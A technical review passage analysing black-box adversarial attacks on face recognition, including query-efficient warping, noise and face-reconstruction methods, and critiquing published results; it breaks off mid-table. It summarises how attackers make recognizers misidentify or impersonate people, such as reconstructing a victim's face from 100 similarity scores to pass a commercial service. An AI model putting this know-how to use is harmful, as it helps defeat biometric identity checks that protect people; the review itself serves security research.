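If the recognizer returns a score, the attacker can estimate a gradient by measuring slopes one at a time. Let $\theta$ be a list of $n$ numbers that describe the alteration, such as pixel values or landmark displacements, and let $S$ be the score. One-sided differences give

$$g_i \approx \frac{S(\theta + h\,e_i) - S(\theta)}{h}$$

where $h$ is a small change and $e_i$ applies it to number $i$ only. This takes one query for the current image and one for each number, or $n + 1$ in total:

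| What the attacker changes | Numbers | Queries for one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value of a 112 by 112 crop | 37,632 | 37,633 |
| 68 landmarks, each in two directions | 136 | 137 |
| Five features, each with two shifts and two scales | 20 | 21 |

An attack usually needs several updates, each with a new gradient. The white-box attacks of Dabouei and colleagues took an average of 2.8 updates with free landmarks and 5.2 with whole features. If estimated slopes worked as well as exact ones, these attacks would take about 380 and 110 queries, respectively. Estimating a single gradient over all the pixels takes about 100 times as many queries as the whole landmark attack. Given these estimates, the claim that a good warped image needs a huge number of queries looks surprising. However, the calculation assumes precise scores. If a service rounds its scores to whole percentages, a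 small $h$ may not change the score, and a large one gives a less accurate slope.

With hard labels there are no slopes to measure, but an attacker whose image is exactly on the boundary can still estimate a direction. The program submits $B$ slightly perturbed copies and notes which of them still fool the recognizer. It then averages the perturbations, reversing those that failed. Li and colleagues prove that for very small perturbations at right angles to one another, the expected cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is

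$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{B/n}$$

The constant $c$ is about 0.8 when $n$ is large. The factor $\rho$ is the length of the part of the gradient that lies within the search space, divided by the length of the whole gradient. For a search over all the pixels of the crop, $\rho$ is 1, but 100 queries give a similarity of only 0.04, compared with $0.69\rho$ for a search over 136 numbers.

The value of $\rho$ therefore determines whether a smaller space helps. A space of $n$ dimensions picked at random from $N$ contains a share of about $\sqrt{n/N}$ of the gradient, and this reduced share exactly cancels the benefit of having fewer dimensions. The attacker needs a space that contains a larger share than a random one would. A coarse grid does, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Movements of facial features probably do too, because Strehle and colleagues found that embeddings respond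 strongly to them, but their study did not measure $\rho$.

Li and colleagues tested coarse grids on a model that recognized 100 celebrities, and chose the wrong identity beforehand. After 5,000 queries, 96% of their images had a mean squared error below $10^{-4}$, compared with 76% for HopSkipJump, which perturbs every pixel.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses attacks that change every pixel by the same amount and search only for the right pattern of plus and minus signs. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, its theorem gives a loose upper limit of about 15 trillion random patterns for an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient. A normal approximation puts the number closer to 50 million, which is still impractical. Efficient attacks of this type flip the signs of whole blocks of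 pixels and then divide the blocks.

Liu and colleagues also show that a query achieves little when a block contains pixels whose gradients point in opposite directions, because their effects cancel. The same cancellation slowed the grouped landmark attack. Liu and colleagues instead use blocks that follow the pattern of the starting noise.

### What a small space costs

Dong and colleagues tried grids of several sizes. The smallest, 15 by 15 points, made the search converge faster but left relatively large distortions. Each point on that grid covers more than 7 pixels in each direction, so the attacker can add only broad blotches. The image closest to the original that still fools the recognizer may need finer detail. They settled on a 45 by 45 grid as a compromise.

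When Maho and colleagues tested photographs of objects, the type of space made more difference than its size. They drew random directions from the lower frequencies of the image, which correspond to smooth patterns. With a frequency transform of the whole image, using half of the frequencies gave an average $\ell_2$ distortion of 15.4 after 1,000 queries, slightly better than the 17.2 for unrestricted pixels. Using a quarter gave 21.2, worse than no restriction. When they transformed blocks of 8 by 8 pixels instead, a quarter of the frequencies gave 9.9 and half gave 10.7.

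The best attack also depends on how many queries are allowed. SurFree uses no queries to estimate gradients and at first had less distortion than its competitors, but QEBA overtook it at around 3,750 queries and had the smaller distortion after 10,000.

Warp attacks search over far fewer numbers than even the 15 by 15 grid, which has 675, so the small search space may limit them more. The free-landmark attack of Dabouei and colleagues almost always succeeded when it could move the whole face, but usually failed when it could move only the jaw. It had exact gradients, so a shortage of queries did not cause these failures. An attacker searching a small space may find an answer quickly, have to accept large movements, or find nothing.

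### Placing noise by the shape of the face

Byun and colleagues reduced the search with the Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack (GADA), which uses the three-dimensional shape of the face to decide where to add noise. Despite its name, GADA does not warp the image.

A program first fits a 3D model to the face in the photograph, which it needs to do only once. The attack then creates noise on a flat map of the face's surface and projects it onto the face. The background stays clean, so the attacker needs no queries to remove noise from it.

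The flat map also makes noise reusable, because a given point on it always corresponds to the same part of the face. After each dodging attack, the program stores the finished noise in a dictionary. For a new photograph, it uses a surrogate model to find the most similar earlier face, then applies that face's noise and strengthens it by 5% at a time until the image fools the target. The search then starts from a much better image than random noise would give.

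Byun and colleagues added these ideas to the evolutionary attack and tested it on 500 pairs of LFW photographs against an ArcFace model. The table gives the average number of queries needed to reduce the noise to a given $\ell_2$ norm, and the norm reached after a fixed number of queries. A norm of 2 corresponds to a typical change of 2.6 brightness steps.

| Dodging attack | Queries to norm 4 | Queries to norm 2 | Norm after 1,000 | Norm after 10,000 |
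|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 3,561 | 6,445 | 13.73 | 1.44 |
| With noise on the face only | 2,155 | 4,697 | 7.99 | 1.20 |
| With reused noise as well | 1,778 | 4,275 | 6.39 | 1.19 |

A better start shortens the early part of the search but leaves the slow final part much as it was. GADA cut the queries needed to reach norm 2 by a third. The full version needed 1,783 fewer queries than the original attack to reach norm 4, but saved only another 387 between norm 4 and norm 2. After 10,000 queries, reusing noise made almost no difference.

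The gain was smaller against CurricularFace, a deeper and more accurate recognizer, where the average fell from 6,802 queries to 5,166. Impersonation attacks cannot use the dictionary, and their average against ArcFace fell from 7,323 queries to 6,277.

### Query-efficient attacks from 2025 and 2026

The cleanest recent hard-label results on faces come from Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a shorter code and then rebuilds it. Earlier attacks of this kind searched over codes and submitted the rebuilt image, but rebuilding loses fine detail, so the result could never quite match the original photograph. Khine and colleagues submit

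$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

where $z_s$ is the code of the original, $z$ is the altered code and $G$ rebuilds an image from a code. Rebuilding errors common to $G(z)$ and $G(z_s)$ cancel, and the original photograph keeps its detail.

They tested it on portraits of celebrities, with the wrong identity chosen beforehand, and measured closeness by LPIPS distance, where lower is better:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
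|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, all pixels | 0.287 | 0.187 | 0.132 | 0.067 |
| Latent-HSJA, rebuilt images | 0.119 | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The new attack came almost as close to the original image in 1,000 queries as HopSkipJump did in 10,000. Latent-HSJA started well but then improved little because it searches a restricted space. In a test on gender classification, it was ahead of the new attack after 1,000 queries but behind after 3,000.

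Khine and colleagues attribute part of their success to a search space with up to twice as many dimensions as the code. But their proof gives only an upper limit, and because $z_s$ is fixed for any one photograph, the attack still searches no more dimensions than the code has. The more convincing explanation is that the attack keeps the original photograph as its base. The target was also a fairly small network that picks a name from a fixed list, which may be easier to fool than a modern recognizer that compares embeddings.

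Attackers can also spread the queries over many images by reusing one patch. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues used about 10,000 score queries to an ArcFace model to design a grey forehead patch for dodging. The patch is meant to work on any face, so using it on 1,000 photographs would average about 10 queries per photograph. It also fooled FaceNet, which the search had not used. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) reports success rates above 90% for impersonation with patches, using fewer queries than earlier patch attacks. Patches save queries but make the image look worse, since anyone can see them.

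The lowest query count comes from an attack that does not keep its images close to an original photograph. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) submit 100 fixed faces to the recognizer and record each one's similarity score against the enrolled victim. Each score gives one equation for the victim's position in the embedding space of a surrogate model. Solving the equations together gives an estimate of the embedding, from which another network generates a face. With LFW photographs as the enrolled faces, these generated faces passed Amazon's Rekognition service 92.8% of the time at a threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Earlier score-based attacks used between 4,000 and 50,000 queries, except for one that also used 100. When Kim and colleagues repeated that attack, it passed the same threshold less than 1% of the time.

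This is the extreme case of the dimension argument, with 100 queries for 100 unknown numbers. A related method, *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), also reconstructs faces from similarity scores by searching a small space made up of the main ways face photographs vary. Greater precision still takes more queries. At Rekognition thresholds of 80 and 90, the attack by Kim and colleagues succeeded almost every time with 60 queries, while at 99 its success rate stayed low up to about 50 queries and then rose steeply.

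The generated faces do not look like the people they match, and they are not altered versions of anyone's photograph. There is therefore no original to measure their distance from, and the 100 queries are not comparable to the thousands that noise attacks need to produce a clean copy of a particular picture.

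## How is a warp found when the attacker can only submit images?

A black-box attacker has no gradients to show which way to move the nose or the mouth, and estimating them takes queries. Two published attacks on face recognition try to avoid most of those queries. Amora, from 2019, collects warps that fooled a recognizer on some people's faces and uses them to predict a warp for somebody else's. RAF, from 2022, tries a short list of ready-made edits, such as a smile or raised eyebrows, and stops as soon as the recognizer gets the person wrong. Neither attack lets the attacker choose whom the altered face will match.

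### Collecting smiles that fool a recognizer

*Amora* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019) started with portraits of 182 celebrities who faced the camera or nearly did. StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic faces, made 100 pictures of each celebrity in which the smile changed a little at a time. Another network, FlowNet2, estimated how far each pixel had moved horizontally and vertically between the pictures. These shifts formed a displacement field for each smile.

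The team trained two recognizers of the VGG-Face family and submitted the smiling pictures to them. One used the VGG16 network and could identify 2,000 people. The other used the newer ResNet50 and could identify 1,000. A picture counted as a success if the recognizer misidentified the person or if its confidence in the person's identity was below 0.6. By this rule, 9,621 displacement fields (53% of the pictures) worked against VGG16 and 10,536 (58%) worked against ResNet50.

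The confidence rule is lenient because it counts a picture as a successful attack even when the recognizer picks the right person out of 2,000 with a confidence of 0.55. The attacker can also apply the rule only if the recognizer outputs scores.

### Predicting a warp for a new face

The attack assumes that similar faces need similar warps. It joins each successful picture and its displacement field into one long column of numbers:

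$$z_i = \begin{bmatrix} x_i - \mu_x \\ f_i^h - \mu_h \\ f_i^v - \mu_v \end{bmatrix}$$

$x_i$ holds the brightness of the $N$ pixels in the picture, and $f_i^h$ and $f_i^v$ hold their horizontal and vertical shifts. $\mu_x$, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_v$ are the averages over all the successful pairs. Each column has $3N$ numbers, and the program can give some of them zero weight. Wang and colleagues did this for everything outside a tight crop of the face.

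Principal component analysis then finds the patterns along which these columns vary most. If the matrix $X$ contains all the columns, the main pattern is the list $w$ of length 1 that maximizes

$$w^\top X X^\top w$$

and each further pattern does the same at right angles to the ones already found. Because the columns combine pictures with shifts, so do the patterns. One of them might pair full cheeks with an outward movement of the mouth corners, if those two things tend to occur together in the data.

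For a new face $y$, the program works out how much of each pattern it needs to rebuild the picture as closely as possible, and then combines the shifts in the same amounts:

$$\alpha = (W_x^\top W_x)^{-1} W_x^\top y, \qquad f_y = W_f\,\alpha$$

The columns of $W_x$ are the picture parts of the top $K$ patterns, and the columns of $W_f$ are the matching shifts. The list $\alpha$ contains the $K$ amounts.

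Suppose there is only one pixel, one shift and one pattern. The pattern is 0.6 for the pixel and 0.8 for the shift, so a face that is brighter there also moves further. If the pixel in a new face is 0.3 brighter than average, the amount of the pattern in that face is $0.6 \times 0.3 / 0.6^2 = 0.5$, and the predicted shift is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The real calculation does this for every pixel at once. The program can then scale the whole field of shifts up or down before it warps the photograph.

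The recognizer's output affects these formulas only by determining which smiles go into the data, and more than half of them went in. The fields that worked may therefore look much like those that failed, in which case $f_y$ is little more than the smile one would expect on a face of that shape. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by also learning the patterns from all 18,200 pictures, successful or not, and comparing the results, but they report no such comparison.

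A displacement field also reproduces only part of a smile. It can pull the corners of a closed mouth outward, but it cannot reveal teeth that the photograph does not show, and it does not add the shading of a raised cheek.

### Success at different strengths

For the attack, Wang and colleagues warped photographs of 120 people, using 1,141 photographs for VGG16 and 1,159 for ResNet50. They measured the strength of a warp by the $\ell_2$ norm of its displacement field, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. VGG-Face networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and dividing the norm of a field that size by 224 gives the distance a typical pixel moves.

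Both recognizers pick from a fixed list of names, which researchers call the closed-set case. For the open-set case, which is closer to real systems, Wang and colleagues trained versions of both networks on 500 people and tested them on others. They report the share of genuine pairs these versions accept when the threshold allows one false match in 1,000.

| $\ell_2$ norm | Typical movement, pixels | VGG16, success | ResNet50, success | Open-set ResNet50, genuine pairs accepted |
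|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warp | 0 | not given | not given | 93.4% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 34% | 2% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 34% | 1% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 50% | 8% | 92.9% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 52% | 16% | 90.4% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 61% | 37% | 79.0% |
| 600 | 2.7 | 61% | 60% | 64.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that success rises with strength, which is clearly true. They also conclude that VGG16 is much more vulnerable than ResNet50, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

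Without a fixed norm, the predicted fields at their natural size succeeded on 45.5% of images against VGG16 but only 4.3% against ResNet50. Doubling their size raised the ResNet50 figure to 10.6%. The 60% in the table therefore comes from fields enlarged to many times their natural size.

The 4.3% is surprisingly low, given that 58% of StyleGAN's smiling pictures fooled the same recognizer earlier. Some of the gap must come from errors in the prediction. But the pictures also differed from real photographs in ways that a displacement field does not record, such as the skin texture that StyleGAN generates. If those differences caused many of the recognizer's failures, the fields that the program kept contributed little to fooling it, and copying them to a real photograph would achieve little. This is an inference, but it could easily be tested by warping the original 182 portraits with their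 own fields and submitting them again.

### What does 34% at almost no movement mean?

At a norm of 2, a typical pixel moves by a hundredth of its width. Where neighbouring pixels differ by 20 brightness steps out of 255, this shift changes the value by about 0.2 of a step, which rounding would remove when the picture is saved as an ordinary image file. The submitted image is therefore practically the same as the original photograph over most of the face, yet the attack is still counted as successful on a third of the images against VGG16.

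The most likely explanation is that those images would have counted as successes without any warp. Wang and colleagues state the 0.6 rule for the stage in which they collected smiles. If they applied it in the final test too, every photograph that VGG16 recognized with low confidence would count as a success before it was warped. That could easily be a third of the photographs, since the network had to tell 2,000 people apart after training on about 21 photographs of each. Photographs it misidentified would also count.

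The other figures fit this reading. Success against VGG16 stays at 34% as the norm rises from 2 to 10, which would be odd if the warp were causing it. The open-set scores hardly change over the same range. The closed-set tests include no results for unwarped photographs, so the reading remains an inference, but no other explanation for the constant 34% is obvious.

The comparison between the networks also changes if the images that failed at a norm of 2 would have failed anyway. On that assumption, the strongest warp made recognition fail for about 41% of the remaining images with VGG16 and about 59% with ResNet50. At a norm of 100, the figures are 24% for VGG16 and 6% for ResNet50. So VGG16 starts to fail at smaller norms, but ResNet50 is more vulnerable to strong warps. The open-set tests also showed a larger effect on ResNet50 at a norm of 600, where the share of genuine pairs accepted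 fell by 29 points, compared with 12 points for VGG16 (from 94.7% to 82.7%).

The VGG16 figures also probably come from a test of only 44 images or 44 people. Allowing for rounding, they are all multiples of 1/44 (0.295 is 13/44, 0.341 is 15/44 and 0.455 is 20/44). Rates computed from 1,141 photographs would not all fit this pattern. The ResNet50 rates that Wang and colleagues give to three decimals similarly fit a test of 208. If the VGG16 test used 44 images, the rise from 34% to 61% is from 15 images to 27, and the margin of error on the 61% runs from about 47% to 74%.

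For a present-day system the open-set column matters most. In that column, the recognizer loses 3 percentage points when a warp moves a typical pixel by almost one pixel, and only warps about twice that size reduce performance substantially. Mild warps slightly improved the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the point where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. For ResNet50, it fell from 1.52% to 1.30% at a norm of 110, then rose to 4.21% at 600.

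### Were the learned warps better than random ones?

Wang and colleagues compared their learned fields with two kinds of control on VGG16. In one, they shuffled a learned field's shifts among the pixels. In the other, they drew every shift at random. They then sorted the successes by SSIM. The table covers the learned fields and three random distributions, two uniform over a range of pixels and one normal with a standard deviation of one pixel.

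| SSIM | Learned fields | Uniform, −2 to 1 | Uniform, −1 to 1 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 37.3% | 4.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 7.3% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 4.8% | 7.9% | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 0% | 12.8% | 18.1% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0% | 27.8% | 34.6% | 22.4% |

Wang and colleagues call these attack success rates, but each cell is evidently a share of all attempts at all strengths. The column for learned fields adds up to 49.4%, which matches the average success rate over all 20 strengths in the main VGG16 test. So 37.3% appears to be the share of all attempts that fooled the recognizer with an SSIM above 0.95, not the chance that a warped image with an SSIM that high fools it. The table shows how the successes were spread across the bands, but not how many attempts in each band failed.

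Much of the top cell also comes from images that needed almost no warping. If recognition fails on 15 of the 44 photographs at every warp strength, those photographs account for 300 of the 434 successful attacks that the percentages imply. Most of those 300 warped images would score close to 1 on SSIM, because most of the warps were weak.

The remaining comparison is with random fields, which reached 3% to 5% in the top band, against 37.3% for the learned fields. Independent random shifts break up fine detail such as eyelashes, which lowers SSIM, while a smooth warp such as a smile moves neighbouring pixels together. Shuffling a learned field also destroys its smoothness, so none of the controls was a smooth warp. The comparison therefore shows only that smooth warps preserve SSIM better than rough ones. To show that the learned fields contain something useful about the recognizer, Wang and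 colleagues would have needed smooth controls, such as a random smooth warp of the same size or the field predicted for a different person.

The learned fields did not come first on the other measure of closeness, the cosine similarity between the two images. In the band from 0.998 to 1, they succeeded on 42.0% of attempts, while the random fields between −1 and 1 succeeded on 44.4%. But Wang and colleagues write that their fields beat all three random baselines in that band.

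No viewers rated the images. Wang and colleagues show three people's faces warped at various strengths and describe the attack's output as visually realistic. They assume that people would notice nothing when SSIM and cosine similarity are both high, but a high SSIM alone cannot establish that for a warp.

### A transfer rate that does not fit

If a warp that fools one recognizer usually fools another, an attacker can collect smile warps that fool a model on their own computer, then use them on the target. Wang and colleagues report that images that fooled either VGG16 or ResNet50 also fooled the other about 93% of the time when they set the warp's strength by the $\ell_2$ norm, and 89% when they limited the largest single shift.

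These rates are hard to reconcile with the main results. At a norm of 200, the attack succeeded on 52% of images against VGG16. If 93% of those also fooled ResNet50, ResNet50's failure rate at that strength should be at least 48%, but it was 16% in the main test. The two tests used different sets of photographs, which may explain the discrepancy. ResNet50 could name only 1,000 people, so it would misidentify anyone else whether or not the photograph was warped, and the error would count as a successful transfer. *Amora* does not break down the transfer results finely enough to confirm or exclude this, so the results are weak evidence that warps carry over from one recognizer to another.

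### RAF: a handful of preset edits

Kasichainula and colleagues used no learning. Their program detects the features of the face and applies small preset edits in sequence. It bends the mouth into a smile, raises the eyebrows and stretches the nose. After each edit, the program submits the image. If the recognizer still identifies the right person, the program adds the next edit to the previous ones, which is why the method is called recursive. The attack used fewer than seven queries.

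The possible sequences of edits form a tree. The original photograph is the root, each branch applies one edit at one strength, and the image at the end of a branch is the starting point for further edits. With three edits at two strengths each, and each edit used at most once, there are 6 images after one edit, 24 after two and 48 after three, or 78 in all. An attacker with six queries can test only a few of them. RAF saves queries by following one path down the tree instead of searching the whole tree, so it may miss a better image on another branch.

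A smile and raised eyebrows are sensible first edits because they move whole features, as GFLM does, and don't look odd to a viewer. If an edit fails to fool the recognizer, it stays in the image when the next one is added, so after several failures the face has a smile, raised eyebrows and a long nose.

The low number of queries does not by itself show that the attack works well, because the attack gives up after six attempts. It should be judged by how often it succeeds within that limit, but the paper's table makes this hard to do. The table gives counts of successes for dodging and for impersonation, against one commercial service and three open models, without saying clearly how many photographs each count is out of. A count of 50 would be excellent out of 60 photographs but poor out of 1,000.

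The match thresholds differed between models and between datasets. A strict threshold raises the dodging count, because dodging here means that the system recognizes nobody. A loose one raises the impersonation count, which here includes any wrong name the system returns. A higher count against one model may therefore reflect its threshold rather than a weakness to warps.

For the commercial service, the table lists the same figures for dodging and impersonation, although a single answer cannot both name a wrong person and name nobody. Two separate counts could be equal by coincidence, but it is more likely that one set of results was entered twice, and the table does not show which kind of success it records. The figures are dated in any case, since they describe the service as it worked in 2022 and providers replace their models.

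None of the tests required a match with a particular victim. To get into one person's account, the attacker would need a warp that moves the embedding towards that person's, and there is no reason to expect a smile followed by raised eyebrows to do that.

Kasichainula and colleagues offer RAF as a way around the trade-off between image quality and number of queries, but they measured only the queries. They report neither a measure of closeness to the original image nor ratings by viewers.

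The experiment makes it plausible that some faces are so close to a recognizer's threshold that an ordinary change of expression pushes them over it. Finding such a face takes few queries, and an attacker who can choose among many photographs would benefit. Such faces would be unsurprising in a system that also rejects a few percent of genuine, unedited pairs.

### Searching for a displacement field with scores

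The fullest later attempt to find a warp by queries concerns objects instead of faces. Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, attack ordinary image classifiers that return scores, and accept any wrong label. Their method first separates a photograph into a slightly blurred copy and the fine detail that the blur removed:

$$x = x_{low} + x_{high}$$

It then warps only the detail and puts the two back together. To find the displacement field, the program keeps a current field $\mu$ and submits ten images with small random variations $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_{10}$ of it. From the scores it computes a loss for each, made up of the margin by which the right label still leads and a penalty on uneven movement like the one in stAdv. After standardizing the losses to an average of zero, it moves the field away from the variations that did badly and towards those that did well:

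$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \hat{L}_k\,\epsilon_k$$

where $\hat{L}_k$ is the standardized loss and $\eta$ the step size. The limit on each pixel's movement starts at 0.1 and rises during the search, so the program tries the gentlest warps first.

Against a VGG-19 network, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of photographs in each of four standard collections with at most 1,000 queries per image. It took between 133 and 242 queries on average. It needed far more against networks trained on adversarial noise to resist attacks. On ImageNet photographs, it fooled these networks on 45% to 70% of images with 1,000 queries, depending on the network, and on 95% to 98% with 10,000.

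A couple of hundred queries is very few for a search over the 100,352 shifts in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. A gradient estimate from ten random variations has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient, so twenty such rounds give the program very little guidance. A more likely explanation for the speed is that ordinary classifiers fail easily when an image's fine detail is shifted in almost any direction. Liu and colleagues did find that it matters a great deal which part of the image is warped. When they warped the blurred copy instead of the fine detail, success dropped to between 28% and 48%.

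That result makes STBA less relevant to faces than it first appears. The blur covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so only the sharpest edges and the skin texture shift, while the nose, the mouth and the outline of the jaw remain in the part of the picture that does not move. The spacing of facial features would therefore be unchanged for a recognizer that responds to it. The image stays very close to the original, with an average SSIM of 0.988 on ImageNet, the best of the six attacks compared. On LPIPS, STBA came second with 0.016, behind the 0.014 of AdvFlow, which adds noise through a generative model. Liu and colleagues also admit that some of their images show jagged distortion, which they attribute to the difficulty of computing a finer field from estimated gradients.

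### Neighbouring methods on faces

*Deep keypoints adversarial attack on face recognition systems* (BenSaid, Neji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original idea. Its attack, DKA2, moves the 68 facial landmarks and adds a mask of changed pixel values. The paper reports that DKA2 made black-box face matchers reject the right person up to 97.03% of the time, on LFW and on a collection of frontal and profile photographs. The abstract does not give a number of queries for this rate, and because the rate is for both changes combined, it does not show how much moving the landmarks contributed.

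Other researchers change the shape of a face through a generative model. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) introduced Latent-HSJA, whose curve flattened early in the comparison by Khine and colleagues. Latent-HSJA describes a face by the 9,216 numbers that a version of StyleGAN uses to generate it. It runs a hard-label search over those numbers, starting from a picture of a victim chosen beforehand and moving towards the attacker's own face. Pose, expression, hair and colouring can all change together during the search, so this is not a warp in the strict sense, although the facial features do move.

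Latent-HSJA gives a presentable face from the beginning. Against a model that recognized 307 celebrities, its average LPIPS distance after 500 queries was 0.164, about half HopSkipJump's 0.313. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the lower distance, 0.029 against 0.049. The comparison is skewed in favor of Latent-HSJA, because Na and colleagues measured its distance from StyleGAN's reconstruction of the attacker's photograph but measured HopSkipJump's from the photograph itself.

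They also tested Clarifai's commercial celebrity recognizer, which could recognize more than 10,000 people, with the company's permission. They ran five attacks of about 20,000 queries each, which would cost around $20 per attack at Clarifai's price of a tenth of a cent per query. The average LPIPS distance was 0.125, whereas the same attack had reached 0.119 against the laboratory model after 1,000 queries. Five attacks are too few for a precise ratio, but the service, with its far larger gallery, evidently took many more queries to reach a similar distance, at least when the attacker had to match one particular person.

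Work on expressions has since moved away from querying. Le and Woo find the direction for their expression edits by training a generative model instead of searching against the target. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, 2025) cuts queries further, to a single batch of 100 face images fixed in advance. The attack then generates a new face, which Amazon's face comparison service accepted as the chosen victim more than 93% of the time at the default threshold. Neither this attack nor the 2026 attack that reconstructs a face from 100 scores warps an existing photograph.

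Black-box warping remains a small field. The table of attacks in the November 2026 survey by Kilany and Mahfouz includes neither Amora nor RAF. No one seems to have tried the most obvious experiment, which is to take the 68 landmarks, or the five features of GFLM, and estimate from a recognizer's scores which way to move each one. That search should need only a few hundred queries. Amora instead predicts its warp from other people's smiles, RAF picks from a fixed list, and STBA moves fine detail all over the picture.

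## Do the studies of warped faces show the claimed trade-off?

The studies do not show the claimed trade-off, although a weaker version of the claim holds up. The trade-off would mean that an attacker who made more queries would get better images, but none of the studies behind the claim varied the number of queries and measured the quality of the resulting images.

### The claim and the two attacks behind it

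In a July 2022 preprint, Kasichainula and colleagues write that earlier geometric attacks either produce low-quality images or need a huge number of queries. They give GFLM, which moves and resizes whole facial features, as an example of low quality, and Amora, which predicts a warp from other people's smiles, as an example of too many queries. In a table of earlier work, they mark both attacks with a "B" for black-box.

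The claimed trade-off would probably have surprised Wang and colleagues, who developed Amora. They had criticized the noise attack by Dong and colleagues because it "still require[s] many queries", and they list a limited number of queries among the requirements for their own attack.

GFLM and Amora have one fault each, which is weak evidence for a trade-off. A trade-off exists only if fixing one fault makes the other worse, and these two faults could equally be unrelated.

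### GFLM makes no queries

The "B" next to GFLM is a mistake. Dabouei and colleagues call their main experiment a white-box attack and write that their attacker has "full knowledge about the model and its prediction". Kilany and Mahfouz's survey, first published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, also lists GFLM as white-box.

The mistake matters because GFLM cannot represent the low-quality, low-query end of the claimed trade-off. A GFLM attacker needs no queries to build the image, so if the face looks distorted, the attacker did not distort it to save queries, and a larger query budget would not improve it.

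A fair test of the claim would be to run GFLM as a black-box attack, estimating its gradients from a recognizer's scores. Apparently no one has tried this yet.

### Later tests of GFLM

Kasichainula and colleagues could still be right that GFLM's images are poor. Dabouei and colleagues did not score their images, so the evidence has to come from later work, mostly three papers whose first author is Debayan Deb.

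In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) compared GFLM with their new noise attack and with older ones such as PGD. They altered LFW photographs and compared each with other photographs of the same person. A dodging attack succeeded if the similarity fell below a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000.

| Recognizer | GFLM, success | PGD, success |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 23.3% | 99.7% |
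| SphereFace | 29.5% | 99.3% |
| ArcFace | 3.4% | 33.3% |
| Commercial matcher A | 8.9% | 18.7% |
| Commercial matcher B | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Average SSIM of the images | 0.82 | 0.29 |

GFLM's success rate in the original experiment was 99.96%. Deb and colleagues attribute the drop to modern recognizers being robust to geometric deformation, but their method could also explain it. The GFLM program needs a model that picks from a fixed list of names, so they trained one on LFW, computed the warps against it, and tested the warped images on the five recognizers in the table. The GFLM column therefore shows how well the warps transfer from that classifier to systems that compare embeddings.

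A classifier can be much easier to fool than a matcher with a similarity threshold. Suppose a warp lowers a photograph's similarity to the right person from 0.70 to 0.50 and raises its similarity to a stranger to 0.52. A classifier that picks the closest name now picks the stranger, so the attack stops. A matcher with a threshold of 0.28, the one used here for ArcFace, still matches the photograph to the right person. GFLM might have done better against the matcher if it had continued until that similarity fell below the threshold.

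The averages also depend heavily on George W. Bush, who appears in 530 of LFW's photographs. Comparing each of these with the other 529 gives 280,370 comparisons. The test had 484,514 in all, which matches the total from doing this for everyone in the collection. So about 58% of the comparisons were probably between two photographs of Bush, and the success rates may be quite different for other faces.

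A second test, in *FaceGuard*, a study of defences by Deb, Liu and Jain (2020), gave very different results. The researchers again ran GFLM on LFW photographs and tested the images on ArcFace. 32% of the genuine pairs failed to match, compared with 0.2% without an attack, and the average SSIM was only 0.55. The threshold was stricter, at 0.36 instead of 0.28, which would make more pairs fail. The researchers also say they modified the objectives of existing attacks to evade face recognizers.

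The attacks' ranking by image quality also changed. In 2019, GFLM's images were much closer to the originals than PGD's, with an SSIM of 0.82 against 0.29. In 2020, GFLM had the lowest SSIM of six attacks, while PGD scored 0.89. An attack's image quality evidently depends on how strongly the researchers run it. The two tests suggest that GFLM fools ArcFace more often when it can alter the face more, but the change of threshold makes it hard to say how much more often.

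*AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) shows one example of a GFLM face. ArcFace gives it a similarity of 0.33 to the original photograph, below a threshold of 0.36, so the attack counts as a success. An untouched copy would score 1, so the warp changed the embedding a great deal. But the paper's results section uses a threshold of 0.28 for ArcFace, at which the two images would still match.

The paper also describes the images in two incompatible ways. It repeats Dabouei and colleagues' claim that GFLM faces "completely lie on the manifold of natural images", then says that geometric warping can "greatly distort the face image". It reports no viewer ratings to support either statement. Its success rates for GFLM are the 2019 figures again, so they don't count as a further test.

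Low quality is thus a plausible criticism of GFLM at some settings, but for a warp a low SSIM alone can't establish it.

### How many queries does Amora need?

Amora's queries come in two stages. Before attacking anyone, Wang and colleagues submitted their 18,200 smiling pictures to each recognizer, and they reused the results for every face they attacked. If an attacker warps $m$ faces and tries $k$ strengths of warp on each, the average cost is

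$$\text{queries per face} = \frac{18{,}200}{m} + k$$

Wang and colleagues tested 20 strengths for each of their two main measures of a warp's size. An attacker who tried the strengths for one measure in turn and stopped at the first success would make at most 20 tries per face.

| Faces attacked | Share of the first 18,200 | Total with 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
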